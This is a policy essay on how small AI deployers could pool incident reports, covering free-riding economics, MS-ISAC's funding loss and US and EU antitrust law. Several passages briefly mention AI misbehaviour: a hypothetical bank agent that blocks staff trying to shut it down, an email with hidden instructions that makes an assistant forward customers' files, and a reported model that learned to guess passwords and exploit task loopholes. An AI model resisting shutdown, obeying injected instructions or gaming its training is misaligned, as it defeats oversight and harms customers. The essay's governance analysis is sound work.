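In AI testing, shared test scripts can replace a hospital's own scripts but not its local checks. If a consortium persuaded members to drop their local checks as well, they would save money but their patients would be less safe.

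Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached more hopeful results by adding customers to the model. Two competing companies first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Customers buy more when they trust the industry's security. Sharing and investment reinforce each other, so when one company does more of either, its rival does more too. Sharing is worth more when the companies' products are close substitutes, partly because it softens price competition. It is also worth more to larger companies.

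That reasoning fits security vendors, whose corporate customers may well ask about such things, but it fits small deployers badly. Patients don't choose a rural hospital for its record of reporting faults in note-taking software, and a town council has no competitors. Gordon and colleagues' model is closer to the situation of small deployers, because one company's breach in that model doesn't affect the other's profits.

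Gal-Or and Ghose's model also includes the harm a company suffers if its disclosures leak. In January 2003 a security firm, Next Generation Software Services, cut ties with the reporting centre CERT, accusing it of passing the firm's findings to potential competitors. In the model, a leak harms a company less if its rival has disclosed problems too. This may also be true of hospitals, since a hospital that admits a fault looks less careless if it is one of sixty to do so. A consortium could therefore ask several respected members to start reporting together before it recruits the rest.

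Many later models also assume that sharing is beneficial, and few researchers have tested this. Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme pointed out this gap in their 2017 survey, *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*.

### A worked example

Suppose a consortium has 50 members, and each has one incident a year that it could report. A member loses 10 in staff time and risk by reporting, and the report is worth 1 to each of the other 49 members, so the group gains 49 − 10 = 39 from each report. If every member reports, each is 39 better off every year. But each member is 10 better off if it doesn't report, whatever the others do.

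With *n* members, the group's gain per report is (*n* − 1) − 10. This is positive only with 12 or more members, so a smaller consortium would gain nothing from reports this burdensome.

The example also shows why Olson expected large members to make most of the contributions. If one hospital system runs 12 of the 50 hospitals, a report from one of them costs 10 and is worth 11 to the system's other hospitals. The system therefore has reason to report even if nobody else does. But it could also warn only its own hospitals, as United Airlines warned only its own pilots in 1974.

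Now suppose the consortium expels any member that it catches withholding a report. Members value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, those of the year after at 81%, and so on. An honest member gains 39 a year, so expulsion would cost it:

39 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 39 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 351

Withholding a report saves 10. If *q* is the chance that the consortium detects it, honesty pays when:

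*q* × 351 ≥ 10, or *q* ≥ 2.8%

The consortium would need to detect only about 3% of withheld reports. But if legal exposure raises the cost of a report to 40, withholding saves 40 and membership is worth only 49 − 40 = 9 a year. An expelled member then loses 81, so the required detection rate rises to 40 / 81, or about 49%. Because quadrupling the cost of reporting raises the required detection rate about seventeenfold, legal protection for reporters could do more for honesty than any realistic amount of policing.

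Other assumptions matter as well. Each row of this table changes one feature of the original example:

| Change | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Half of each report's value reaches non-members anyway | 8% |
| Only 20 of the other 49 members report | 11% |
| Next year's benefits count half as much as this year's | 26% |
| The penalty is a one-year suspension | 28% |
| A report costs 40 | 49% |

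The second row is realistic for AI, because a vendor that learns of a fault from the consortium may fix it for all its customers. The third row shows a risk for new consortia. If only ten others report, an honest member gives up as much as it receives, so it would lose nothing by being expelled. A consortium in which nobody reports can stay that way indefinitely.

Even a 3% detection rate may be hard to achieve, because many unreported incidents were never noticed. An auditor who compares a hospital's notes with its recordings can find an unreported error but usually can't establish whether anyone concealed it. Laube and Böhme included this difficulty in a 2016 model of compulsory breach reporting and found that a regulator might struggle to set a penalty at which the law did more good than harm.

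If auditors wrongly expelled 5% of honest members each year, about 40% would be gone within ten years. Hospitals with too few staff to notice or report errors would be the most likely to be expelled, and they need the consortium most. The remaining members would lose any reports those hospitals might later have sent. Suspension is milder, but if reports cost 40 it would not work even with perfect detection, because losing a year's membership would be too small a penalty.

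### What predicts sharing in practice

People don't necessarily weigh costs and benefits this way. Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019), in *To share or not to share*, surveyed the 424 members of Switzerland's national ISAC, who were senior managers responsible for their organisations' cybersecurity. Members voluntarily posted threats on a private message board and could meet in person to discuss the details. In late 2017, 262 members responded to the survey, and 188 answered enough questions for the main analysis.

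The survey measured how often members shared their own knowledge and how often they commented when somebody else posted a threat. The average answer on comments fell between "rarely" (less than 10% of the opportunities) and "occasionally" (about 30%). Most members were therefore mainly listening, at least on the message board.

| | Passing on own knowledge | Commenting on others' posts |
|---|---|---|
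| Expects help from others in return | More | More |
| Finds sharing laborious | Less | Less |
| Expects higher pay or job security | More | No clear link |
| Trusts colleagues' information | More | No clear link |
| Believes sharing improves security | No clear link | More |
| Expects a better reputation | No clear link | No clear link |

The results for effort and for help in return agree with the worked example, in which members report if the burden is low and they value what they get back. A member who rated sharing one point more laborious on a five-point scale scored about a quarter of a point lower on passing on knowledge. The difference is modest, but a consortium can change how much effort sharing takes. *Three Articles on the Behavioral Economics of Security Information Sharing* (Mermoud, 2019) makes policy recommendations for reducing that effort.

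The lack of any link between reputation and sharing is evidence against using badges and league tables to reward frequent reporters. However, Mermoud and colleagues caution that their reputation questions came from research on public forums and may not suit a confidential group. Public praise would in any case be awkward for a desk that promises anonymity.

The survey can't establish what causes people to share. Members who share a lot may receive more help and so come to expect it, and people who dislike sharing may describe it as laborious. The answers are also self-reported and come from security managers who had passed background checks. A safety officer at a twenty-bed hospital probably has less time than these managers, so the effort of sharing may matter even more to that officer.

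### What happened when MS-ISAC began to charge

Willingness to pay is separate from willingness to report, and the best recent evidence on it comes from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) runs it for US state and local governments, including schools and public hospitals. Membership was free for more than twenty years. In March 2025 the federal agency CISA cut $10 million, about half of the centre's budget, and the remaining federal money stopped that September, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo) article *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026).

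MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories, when it lost federal funding. By mid-June 2026, membership had fallen 70% to 5,618, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. The remaining members were 21 states, two territories, about 2,700 local bodies that had joined directly, and 2,895 that had joined through statewide memberships bought by their states.

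Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture". Kentucky decided membership was not worth the money. Colorado and Michigan left too, and Virginia was negotiating a smaller agreement. Connecticut paid but was not sure it could continue.

Timing caused some of the losses, since many states had already passed their budgets when the fees arrived. But new budgets took effect in many states in July 2026, and the number of states with statewide memberships rose only from fifteen in June to sixteen in November. The 70% figure also overstates the decline in use of the service. When membership was free, a town that never opened an alert still counted as a member, and CIS first removed the non-payers that used few services.

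Organisations that left MS-ISAC lost early warnings, monitoring and help during an attack. MS-ISAC itself cut staff and replaced its personal welcome sessions with a self-guided tour. Its data supply held up surprisingly well. It still collected from about 400,000 security devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, and Cybersecurity Dive describes the declines as slight. CIS's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* judges the effect of the fees on MS-ISAC's threat intelligence to be "minimal overall", though CIS has a financial interest in that conclusion because it sells the memberships.

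If that is right, most of the members that left had contributed little data. Emailing warnings to one more free-rider costs a centre almost nothing. Driving free-riders away doesn't bring in more reports, and it harms the organisations that stop receiving warnings. However, thousands of local bodies had neither paid nor cancelled by June, and some may still have been sending data, so the supply of data could fall further.

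Cost was not the only obstacle. CIS's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* counts nearly 28,000 organisations covered by statewide memberships, more than MS-ISAC's old peak of just over 19,000 members. These organisations are eligible, but each still has to sign up. By June 2,895 had done so, which would be about a tenth of the total. The count of eligible organisations is undated, so the true share may be somewhat different, but it is clearly low for a service that is free to them. Some may not have heard about it, or may have nobody with time to enrol.

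### How the remedies affect small members

| Remedy | Pays for a reporting desk? | Brings in reports? | Main risk for a small member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered fees | Yes | No | Even the lowest fee may be too high |
| Reports as the price of access | No | Yes, of doubtful quality | It may have no incident to report |
| Paid analysts who collect reports | No, they add to its cost | Yes | Higher dues |
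| Public subsidy | Yes | No | The money can stop suddenly |
| Insurer or accreditor requirements | Indirectly | Only if they cover reporting | Another cost it can't refuse |
| Compulsory reporting | No | Yes, of doubtful quality | Paperwork, penalties and legal exposure |

MS-ISAC's tiered fees start at $1,495 a year for organisations with budgets under $25 million and rise to $29,995 for those with budgets over $1 billion. Small members still pay a larger share of their budgets. A town with a $5 million budget pays 0.03% of it, ten times the share paid by an organisation with a $1 billion budget. Organisations in the lowest tier can ask for a free first year.

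Small members can't support such a centre alone. In June MS-ISAC had 1,592 members in the lowest tier, 254 of them with free or discounted membership. Even if all 1,592 had paid in full, their fees would have raised about $2.4 million a year, less than a quarter of the first federal cut. A larger funder has to cover most of the cost, and a state can do so efficiently. CIS puts the cost of a statewide membership in a large state at $400 to $900 per organisation covered.

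Requiring reports in return for access would penalise small members. A twenty-bed hospital may go more than a year without its staff noticing an incident, so a quota of one report a year would push it to leave or to submit something trivial. MS-ISAC's *Membership Agreement* (2026) for organisations covered by a statewide fee has no quota. Members are in good standing if the fee is paid, they comply with the agreement's terms and they remain eligible, though they also accept a separate charter and rules on exchanging information. An AI consortium could let members contribute in other ways, such as supplying test cases or five doctors for an experiment.

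Paid analysts can reduce the effort of reporting by phoning each member every month, asking what went wrong and writing the report. In the worked example, this might lower the member's cost from 10 to 3 and add 5 to its yearly dues. The group would then gain 49 − 3 − 5 = 41 from each report instead of 39, and the necessary detection rate would fall below 1%. A member would also have to lie to the analyst to hide an incident, which is harder than not filling in a form. Analysts reduce legal risk much less. If they reduced a cost of 40 to 33, the consortium would still have to detect a third of withheld reports.

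Public subsidy reached the most small organisations, but MS-ISAC's history shows the danger of depending on one source of funding. CIS spent about $1 million a month to keep services going in 2025, which a younger body could not have done. A consortium that accepts a grant should build a reserve that lasts until its members can budget for fees. GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* reports that Texas has since bought a membership for its local governments, which covers more than 6,000 public bodies through November 2026.

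Grant rules can also work against pooling. In June 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency said that governments could spend its cybersecurity grants on individual CIS services but not on membership fees that bundle services, because it could not tell whether the price was reasonable (CIS, *Cybersecurity Grant Funding*). CIS appears to have since overcome this restriction, as its *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announces that the grants can now go towards membership. An AI consortium should itemise its prices from the start in case its members need such grants. The grants themselves are uncertain, since officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing Congress to renew the programme in November 2026 (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026).

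Cybersecurity Dive reports that insurers already consider ISAC membership when they assess local governments. A discount for joining an AI consortium would help small members pay their dues. A discount for having few incidents would do harm by rewarding members for not reporting them. The Joint Commission could have more influence over hospitals, since it accredits most of them, but it has so far only recommended voluntary reporting. If it required membership, it would need to accept a cheap option, or the smallest hospitals would face another unavoidable bill.

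Mermoud and colleagues warn against compulsory reporting, which seems the most direct answer to free-riding. People who have to share may comply only formally, with reports that are late, irrelevant or false. Compulsory reporting could also increase US hospitals' legal exposure, because the Patient Safety Organization privilege doesn't cover reports that state law requires. Such rules also take time to settle. NACo's *CISA Schedules Virtual Town Hall for Counties* (2026) shows that CISA was still collecting counties' comments on its cybersecurity reporting rule in June 2026. Compulsion is easier to justify for deaths and serious injuries, which are hard to hide, than for near misses.

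A consortium also has to decide what to withhold from organisations that contribute nothing. MS-ISAC delays what it shares with non-members. According to CIS's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*, they get its finished reports about two weeks after members do, and its security advisories usually within 72 hours. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior official also promised non-payers a free tier with events and access to data, although the details were not final.

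Delaying warnings to members that don't contribute is a poor selective incentive for AI failures. A warning about a minor fault is usually still useful two weeks later, and a consortium can't decently delay one about a fault that could kill someone. It could send those warnings to everyone and reserve its test scripts, its analysts' time and its help with vendors for members that pay or contribute in some other way. Each organisation that uses those services takes up staff time, so a free-rider who used them would leave less for the other members.

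## When does antitrust law restrict what members may tell one another?

Some members of a consortium may be rivals. US antitrust law limits what rivals may agree on, but it permits nearly all reports of AI failures. Members risk violating it when they discuss prices or business plans, or jointly decide what to buy or when to launch.

The more members compete, the more careful they need to be about what they tell one another. Town councils don't compete, and a 1984 federal law protects local governments from antitrust damages. Rural hospitals a hundred miles apart compete very little. Community banks with branches in the same town compete for the same customers, so the examples here use an invented consortium of forty banks in one state, all using the same vendor's model to flag suspicious payments.

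### Two tests for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A violation requires an agreement, so a bank that drops a vendor on its own does not violate Section 1. The agreement need not be in writing. If rival banks tell one another what they plan to charge and then all raise their fees by the same amount, a jury may infer that they agreed to the increase.

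Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two tests they use. Under the per se rule, some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal whatever their effects or motives. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can respond that the agreement also had a benefit, such as a better product, but they may still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit.

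Courts usually judge information exchanges under the rule of reason, considering what the information reveals, how old it is and how few companies share the market. Next month's fees, for example, are more useful to a rival than last year's average.

The Justice Department prosecutes the worst violations as crimes, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. Private plaintiffs, such as a vendor that lost sales, can sue for three times their losses. They can collect the whole sum from any one member, and that member cannot make the others contribute, so a bank with four branches could in theory have to pay for all forty members.

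### Why a safety motive is not enough

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that barred engineers from quoting a price until a client had chosen one of them. The Society argued that bidding on price would tempt engineers to do worse work, and that badly designed buildings and bridges would endanger the public. The Court did not decide whether this was true, because it held that the rule of reason covers only an agreement's effect on competition. A defendant cannot argue that competition itself is harmful, and any exception for an industry has to come from Congress.

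The decision still leaves room for safety work. Suppose the forty banks test their payment model and publish how often it blocks innocent customers. Buyers can then compare products on accuracy, so vendors have to compete on it. A court could count that as a benefit to competition, but it could not accept the argument that customers are safer because the banks agreed to compete less.

Experts disagree about how much cooperation on safety antitrust law allows. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects antitrust specialists' answers to a question about AI safety, one respondent cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies may offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefits. Another thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation.

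### Six things that members might do

| Act | Example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a failure | "Since the March update, the model has been blocking rent payments to new landlords" | Low |
| Share a fix | A setting that stops most of the wrongful blocks | Low, if each bank decides whether to use it |
| Publish a named vendor's test scores | "Product A wrongly blocked 3% of payments in our test" | Low to moderate |
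| Disclose prices paid | "We pay the vendor $40,000 a year" | Moderate to high |
| Disclose launch plans | "We will offer instant AI loan decisions from June" | High |
| Jointly refuse to buy | "None of us will renew until the vendor fixes this" | High |

A description of a failure is about the vendor's product and a past event, so a rival learns nothing from it about what the bank will charge or sell. But a rival who reads that 212 of the bank's 9,000 business payments were blocked learns how much business the bank does. The consortium's analyst can avoid this by giving only the rate, about 2.4%.

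A shared fix becomes risky when members agree to adopt it. Suppose the consortium finds that staff make fewer mistakes if they take longer to review a blocked payment. If the banks agree that none of them will release a blocked payment in under four hours, they have stopped competing on speed. The Justice Department brought a similar case in 1969 against the large US carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that a joint programme on pollution controls had become an agreement not to compete in developing them, and to install them only on agreed dates. The companies settled that year without admitting the charge.

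Publishing scores carries relatively little antitrust risk, even though vendors might object. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled against eye surgeons who had sued the American Academy of Ophthalmology for calling a new operation "experimental". The court found no restraint of trade because the Academy had given an opinion but had not stopped anyone from performing the operation.

The risk rises if the people who control the test compete with the vendor. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic conduit. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard, but the Court let the finding of liability stand. A bank that sells its own fraud software should therefore have no part in scoring a competitor's software.

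The risk of sharing prices depends on what members do with them. Forty banks that agree on the most they will pay are fixing prices as buyers, which is illegal per se. Courts judge comparisons of old invoices under the rule of reason. US agencies once published a "safety zone" for price surveys among health-care providers, a set of conditions under which they would not normally object. A third party had to run the survey, the figures had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to combine data from at least five providers, none with more than a quarter of the weight. The agencies withdrew that policy in 2023, but following its conditions is still a sensible way to design a survey.

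Buying together is different from swapping prices and is often lawful. The withdrawn policy also covered purchasing groups that accounted for less than 35% of a product's total sales, if the purchases came to less than 20% of each competing member's revenue. Sixty rural hospitals, about 1% of US hospitals, would probably have been well within those limits if they had negotiated a shared contract clause about disclosing faults. Each hospital should remain free to sign different terms.

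Launch plans are more sensitive than past prices because rivals can act on them. A bank that hears about a competitor's June launch may decide not to hurry. If the two then agree to wait, a court could treat the agreement as a restriction of output. The consortium's desk can usually avoid discussing launch plans because it needs to know which tools members already use, and only its staff need to see that inventory.

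Lawyers call a joint refusal to buy a group boycott. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers. The dentists argued that insurers might refuse necessary treatment if they judged it from X-rays alone. The Court rejected this defence under the rule of reason, without needing the per se rule. Banks that jointly refused to renew until the vendor cut its price would face more legal risk, because that is close to price-fixing. The consortium can lawfully get much of the same effect by publishing the fault. Banks that read the alert and separately decide to leave have not made an agreement, even if 38 of the 40 do so.

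### The usual safeguards

Trade associations have long dealt with the antitrust risk of rivals meeting, and most of their precautions are inexpensive. The consortium would adopt a written policy listing forbidden subjects, have a lawyer check agendas, and keep minutes. Members would send safety and IT staff to meetings rather than the people who set prices. Anyone who heard a rival start to discuss fees would object, have the objection recorded, and leave if the discussion continued.

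An independent desk also helps because its analysts can collect sensitive details from each bank and release only what the others need. Removing names therefore protects competition as well as the reporter. Membership should be open to any bank that meets published criteria, because excluding a rival from useful warnings could itself restrain trade. The desk should give a vendor the chance to correct mistakes before it publishes the vendor's scores. Its alerts should describe the fault and possible remedies, and each member should decide for itself what to do about the product.

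### What the US agencies have said

Official guidance has long supported this kind of exchange. In 2000 the Justice Department reviewed a plan by EPRI, the utilities' research institute, for its industry to share cybersecurity information. The department did not object, because participants would discuss only security, not prices, purchasing or future products. An AI consortium could adopt almost exactly the same terms.

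In April 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further, stating jointly that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts that they were responding to companies' reluctance to share information on threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same is true of a report that a model blocks rent payments, though the 2014 statement does not cover accidents.

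From 2000 the agencies' broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors offered a safety zone to most ventures whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Forty small banks would easily meet that limit across a state, but two of them could exceed it in one small town. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead reports that the agencies considered them outdated, and that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against withdrawal.

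In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. Just Security reported that RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several other organisations urged them to address AI, but that no guidance on AI security had followed by the summer. None seems to have appeared since. In November, several of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted were still asking for guidance.

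The withdrawal of the earlier guidance did not change the law, and courts still apply the same tests. It mainly affects organisations that can't afford a lawyer's opinion on every project. New guidance would help them, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state officials.

### A research law that suits a standing body

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) in 1984 to encourage joint research. It requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the venture also registers with the Justice Department and the FTC, its members are liable for actual damages instead of triple damages. If a vendor proved that it had lost $500,000, the members would owe legal fees and $500,000 in damages rather than $1.5 million.

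To register, the members must notify the agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement, identifying the parties and describing the venture's aims. The government publishes a notice. The members must also report changes in membership.

Just Security argues that this procedure is of little use to frontier laboratories. A researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw may need to phone a counterpart at another company that afternoon, and the two companies are unlikely to have a formal contract covering the call. Companies with a specific plan can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion, but the answer often takes months.

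A standing consortium avoids this difficulty because its members sign an agreement when they join and know in advance what kinds of information they will exchange. They could register and ask for a business review letter before the desk opens, so that the legal work is done before an urgent fault appears.

The Act also covers much of what such a body would do. Felstead notes that its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing prototypes, and collecting and exchanging research information. Shared test scripts and joint studies of over-reliance should easily qualify. Routine incident alerts are less certain to qualify, but if a court excluded them, members would lose only the limit on damages, since alerts would normally come under the rule of reason anyway.

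The Act excludes exchanges of price or marketing information that the research doesn't reasonably require. It also excludes agreements to restrict output, so it doesn't protect a boycott or a joint delay. Registration makes the membership public, which in a small sector could make it easier to identify which member reported an incident, although a consortium would probably have to name its members anyway to attract others.

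### CISA 2015 and its repeated expiry

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) came 20 months after the agencies' statement and gave companies firmer protection. Private organisations may exchange threat indicators and defensive measures, or help one another against an attack, without violating antitrust law. A separate provision protects them from lawsuits over sharing if they follow the Act's rules and remove irrelevant personal details. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) adds that information shared under the Act is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, which would matter to a town council.

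All of this applies only to cybersecurity. The Act defines a threat in terms of an unauthorised effort to harm a computer system or the information in it. An email with hidden instructions that make a bank's AI assistant forward customers' files should qualify, but a model that blocks a rent payment by mistake does not, because there was no attack. The Act also does not protect price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans, so the riskier acts in the table remain unprotected.

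The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would benefit from an update. One example is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on answers from someone else's model.

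The protections had a ten-year term that expired on September 30, 2025. Congress restored them on November 12 in a bill to reopen the government (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). They lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026, and Congress then renewed them until September 30. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the next extension, to December 11.

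The lapses unintentionally tested how much the protections matter. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, concludes that sharing slowed during the six-week gap but did not collapse. Health-ISAC's chief security officer noticed that companies were less willing to give the government information and were getting less back. An industry association reported that lawyers were more involved.

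Daniel had not seen "too much change" a year after the original expiry, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. These are impressions rather than counts of what people shared. They suggest that established groups keep sharing out of habit and trust. A new consortium has neither, so uncertainty about the law would probably affect it more.

Long-term renewal of the information-sharing law has wide support but has stalled in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will accept it only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social-media companies to remove posts. The Trump administration wants a simple extension. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress on November 1 to add ten years through the annual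 defence bill. The ten-year extension was in the House version of the bill but not the Senate's.

On December 8, with three days left, House members introduced a bill to fund the government until March 19, 2027. The bill would also extend CISA 2015, according to Matishak (2026) in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. The chances of a longer renewal may improve in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, whom Matishak expects to succeed Paul as chair, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension. A consortium that opens in the meantime should write its rules so that it can keep operating lawfully if the Act lapses again.

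### The July 2026 bill on AI risks

On July 23, 2026, two Democratic and two Republican U.S. senators introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would extend the approach of CISA 2015 to dangers from AI. It does not appear to have become law. The bill would cover six kinds of risk. The right-hand column gives the closest equivalent that might occur at a small deployer.

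| Risk in the bill | Nearest example |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | None likely |
| AI gives substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | An outsider uses a company's AI assistant to write attack software |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant impact on security or national public health or safety | A faulty update disables medication software at hundreds of hospitals |
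| People lose much of their ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system | A bank's AI agent blocks the staff who try to switch it off |
| AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | None likely |
| AI is open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that serves one of the four countries | Hackers working for one of them take over a hospital's AI assistant |

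Under the bill, organisations could share information and help one another with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, development or use of AI, the kind of agreement antitrust law treats most harshly. The bill covers any "non-Federal entity", so hospitals could use it as well as laboratories.

The bill's safeguards are strict. A defendant would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. Recipients of information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. Organisations planning a joint delay would first have to describe the risk and the restriction to the Justice Department. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop even a sincere effort if it was likely to increase the risks overall. Like CISA 2015, the bill excludes price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of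 prices from its protection for sharing information. It drops the 2015 Act's references to customer lists and future competitive planning, probably because companies can't coordinate a delay without discussing their plans.

None of the six headings would cover a note-taking tool that omits an allergy, a blocked rent payment, or a chatbot that gives the wrong benefits deadline. Such errors can hurt or kill people, but they don't threaten infrastructure on a national scale or weaken anyone's control over the system. The bill would not cover every attack either. If ordinary criminals tricked an AI assistant into forwarding one clinic's files, the clinic would probably have to rely on CISA 2015.

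This gap matters less than it may seem, because a warning about a missed allergy is already lawful in nearly all circumstances and a consortium has little need for an exemption to send one. The sponsors wanted to protect cooperation that might otherwise be illegal, above all agreements to slow down.

### The argument over an exemption

Supporters of legislation say that legal uncertainty deters cooperation even when a court would eventually approve it. Felstead points out that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, possibly to avoid attention from regulators. Just Security cites testimony that members of the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. Smaller companies may be even more cautious because they have fewer lawyers.

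This is fairly good evidence that lawyers are cautious, but weaker evidence that antitrust is the main obstacle, because much of it comes from the companies that want protection. A company that doesn't want to help a rival can also use legal advice as an excuse. The Just Security article concedes that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too. It is by people whose institute advised on the July bill.

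Opponents worry about what companies would do with an exemption. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one that would let rivals agree to slow AI development. FTC chair Ferguson responded a week later, speaking personally and without naming Anthropic. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The regulation could keep new competitors out, while the exemption let existing ones cooperate.

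Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, of which the steel conduit case is an example. Another expected that any rules Congress wrote would soon be out of date, whereas agencies can easily amend guidance. A third accepted that leaving the law unchanged could discourage some useful cooperation, but thought a standard-setting body could handle safety under existing rules. At least one favoured an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

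The Chamber had asked about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities, and Ferguson addressed the same subject. Neither objected to hospitals or banks warning one another about faulty software. For those organisations the better remedy is guidance, ideally a short statement, like the one from 2014, saying that exchanges of technical information about AI failures are normally lawful. A determined vendor could still sue, but a small bank's lawyer would have something to rely on. The guidance would not affect lawsuits from injured patients or customers, which probably worry most members more.

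### The European rule

EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an exchange of commercially sensitive information can be a violation in itself. Sharing future prices or output plans normally counts as a restriction "by object", so the authorities don't have to prove any effect on competition. Technical reports of AI failures would rarely be commercially sensitive.

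EU law is stricter than US law about companies that only receive a rival's information. If a bank's representative hears a rival's plans at a single meeting, the authorities may presume that the bank used them, unless it clearly objected or reported the matter. Companies generally have to judge for themselves whether an arrangement is lawful, although a standing exemption covers many joint research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%. The UK has a very similar prohibition. Both prohibitions apply only to organisations engaged in economic activity, so the UK's would not normally cover an English council that buys a chatbot to answer residents' questions.

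## What remains out of a consortium's reach?

Members of a consortium can pool only what they know, and they know little about how the AI models they use work internally. A consortium can hire testers if it has the money, and it can get early warning of model changes if it has a good contract. But it can't examine or alter a supplier's model unless the supplier agrees or a law requires the supplier to allow it.

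### A laboratory's safety staff and a consortium's

Developers describe their in-house safety work in system cards, which are published reports on how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* of September 1, 2026, covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions for vetted users. The table compares a laboratory like Anthropic with a well-run consortium of sixty small hospitals.

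| | Laboratory | Consortium | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model internals and training data | Staff can examine both | Neither, unless the developer has published them | A contract, in part; otherwise a law |
| Testing before release | Staff test versions throughout training | Tests products already on sale | A contract for previews of the product; a law for the model |
| Computing budget | Enough to train models | Enough to test them | Money, for testing only |
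| Usage logs | Many customers, within privacy limits | Members' own records | A contract for summaries; a law for serious incidents |
| Power to change the model | Retrains it, adds safeguards or withdraws it | Changes settings or stops using it | A contract or law that requires fixes |
| Specialist staff | People who build and study models | A few testers and analysts | Money, in part |

Finding the cause of a fault can require access to the training process, as one example in the system card shows. Anthropic trained the model partly on simulated computer tasks, some of which accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details. The model then exploited loopholes in other tasks that it had not trained on. Staff checked every task in that part of the training and removed the faulty ones from future runs. A customer might have noticed the model guessing a password but could not have traced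 the behavior to the training tasks.

For their assessment of misbehaviour, Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand and used AI to help review many more. This took "many person-days of expert time", which a consortium could supply. But a consortium could not afford to train a large model again without the faulty tasks, and nobody would give it the model to retrain.

Rare failures are easier to find in a large set of logs. Suppose a note-taking tool makes a dangerous error once in two million notes. Sixty hospitals that each produce 1,000 notes a month would see it about once every three years, while a vendor with forty times as many notes would see it about once a month. A contract could require the vendor to share totals and de-identified examples from all its customers, but privacy law would usually prevent it from handing over other hospitals' records.

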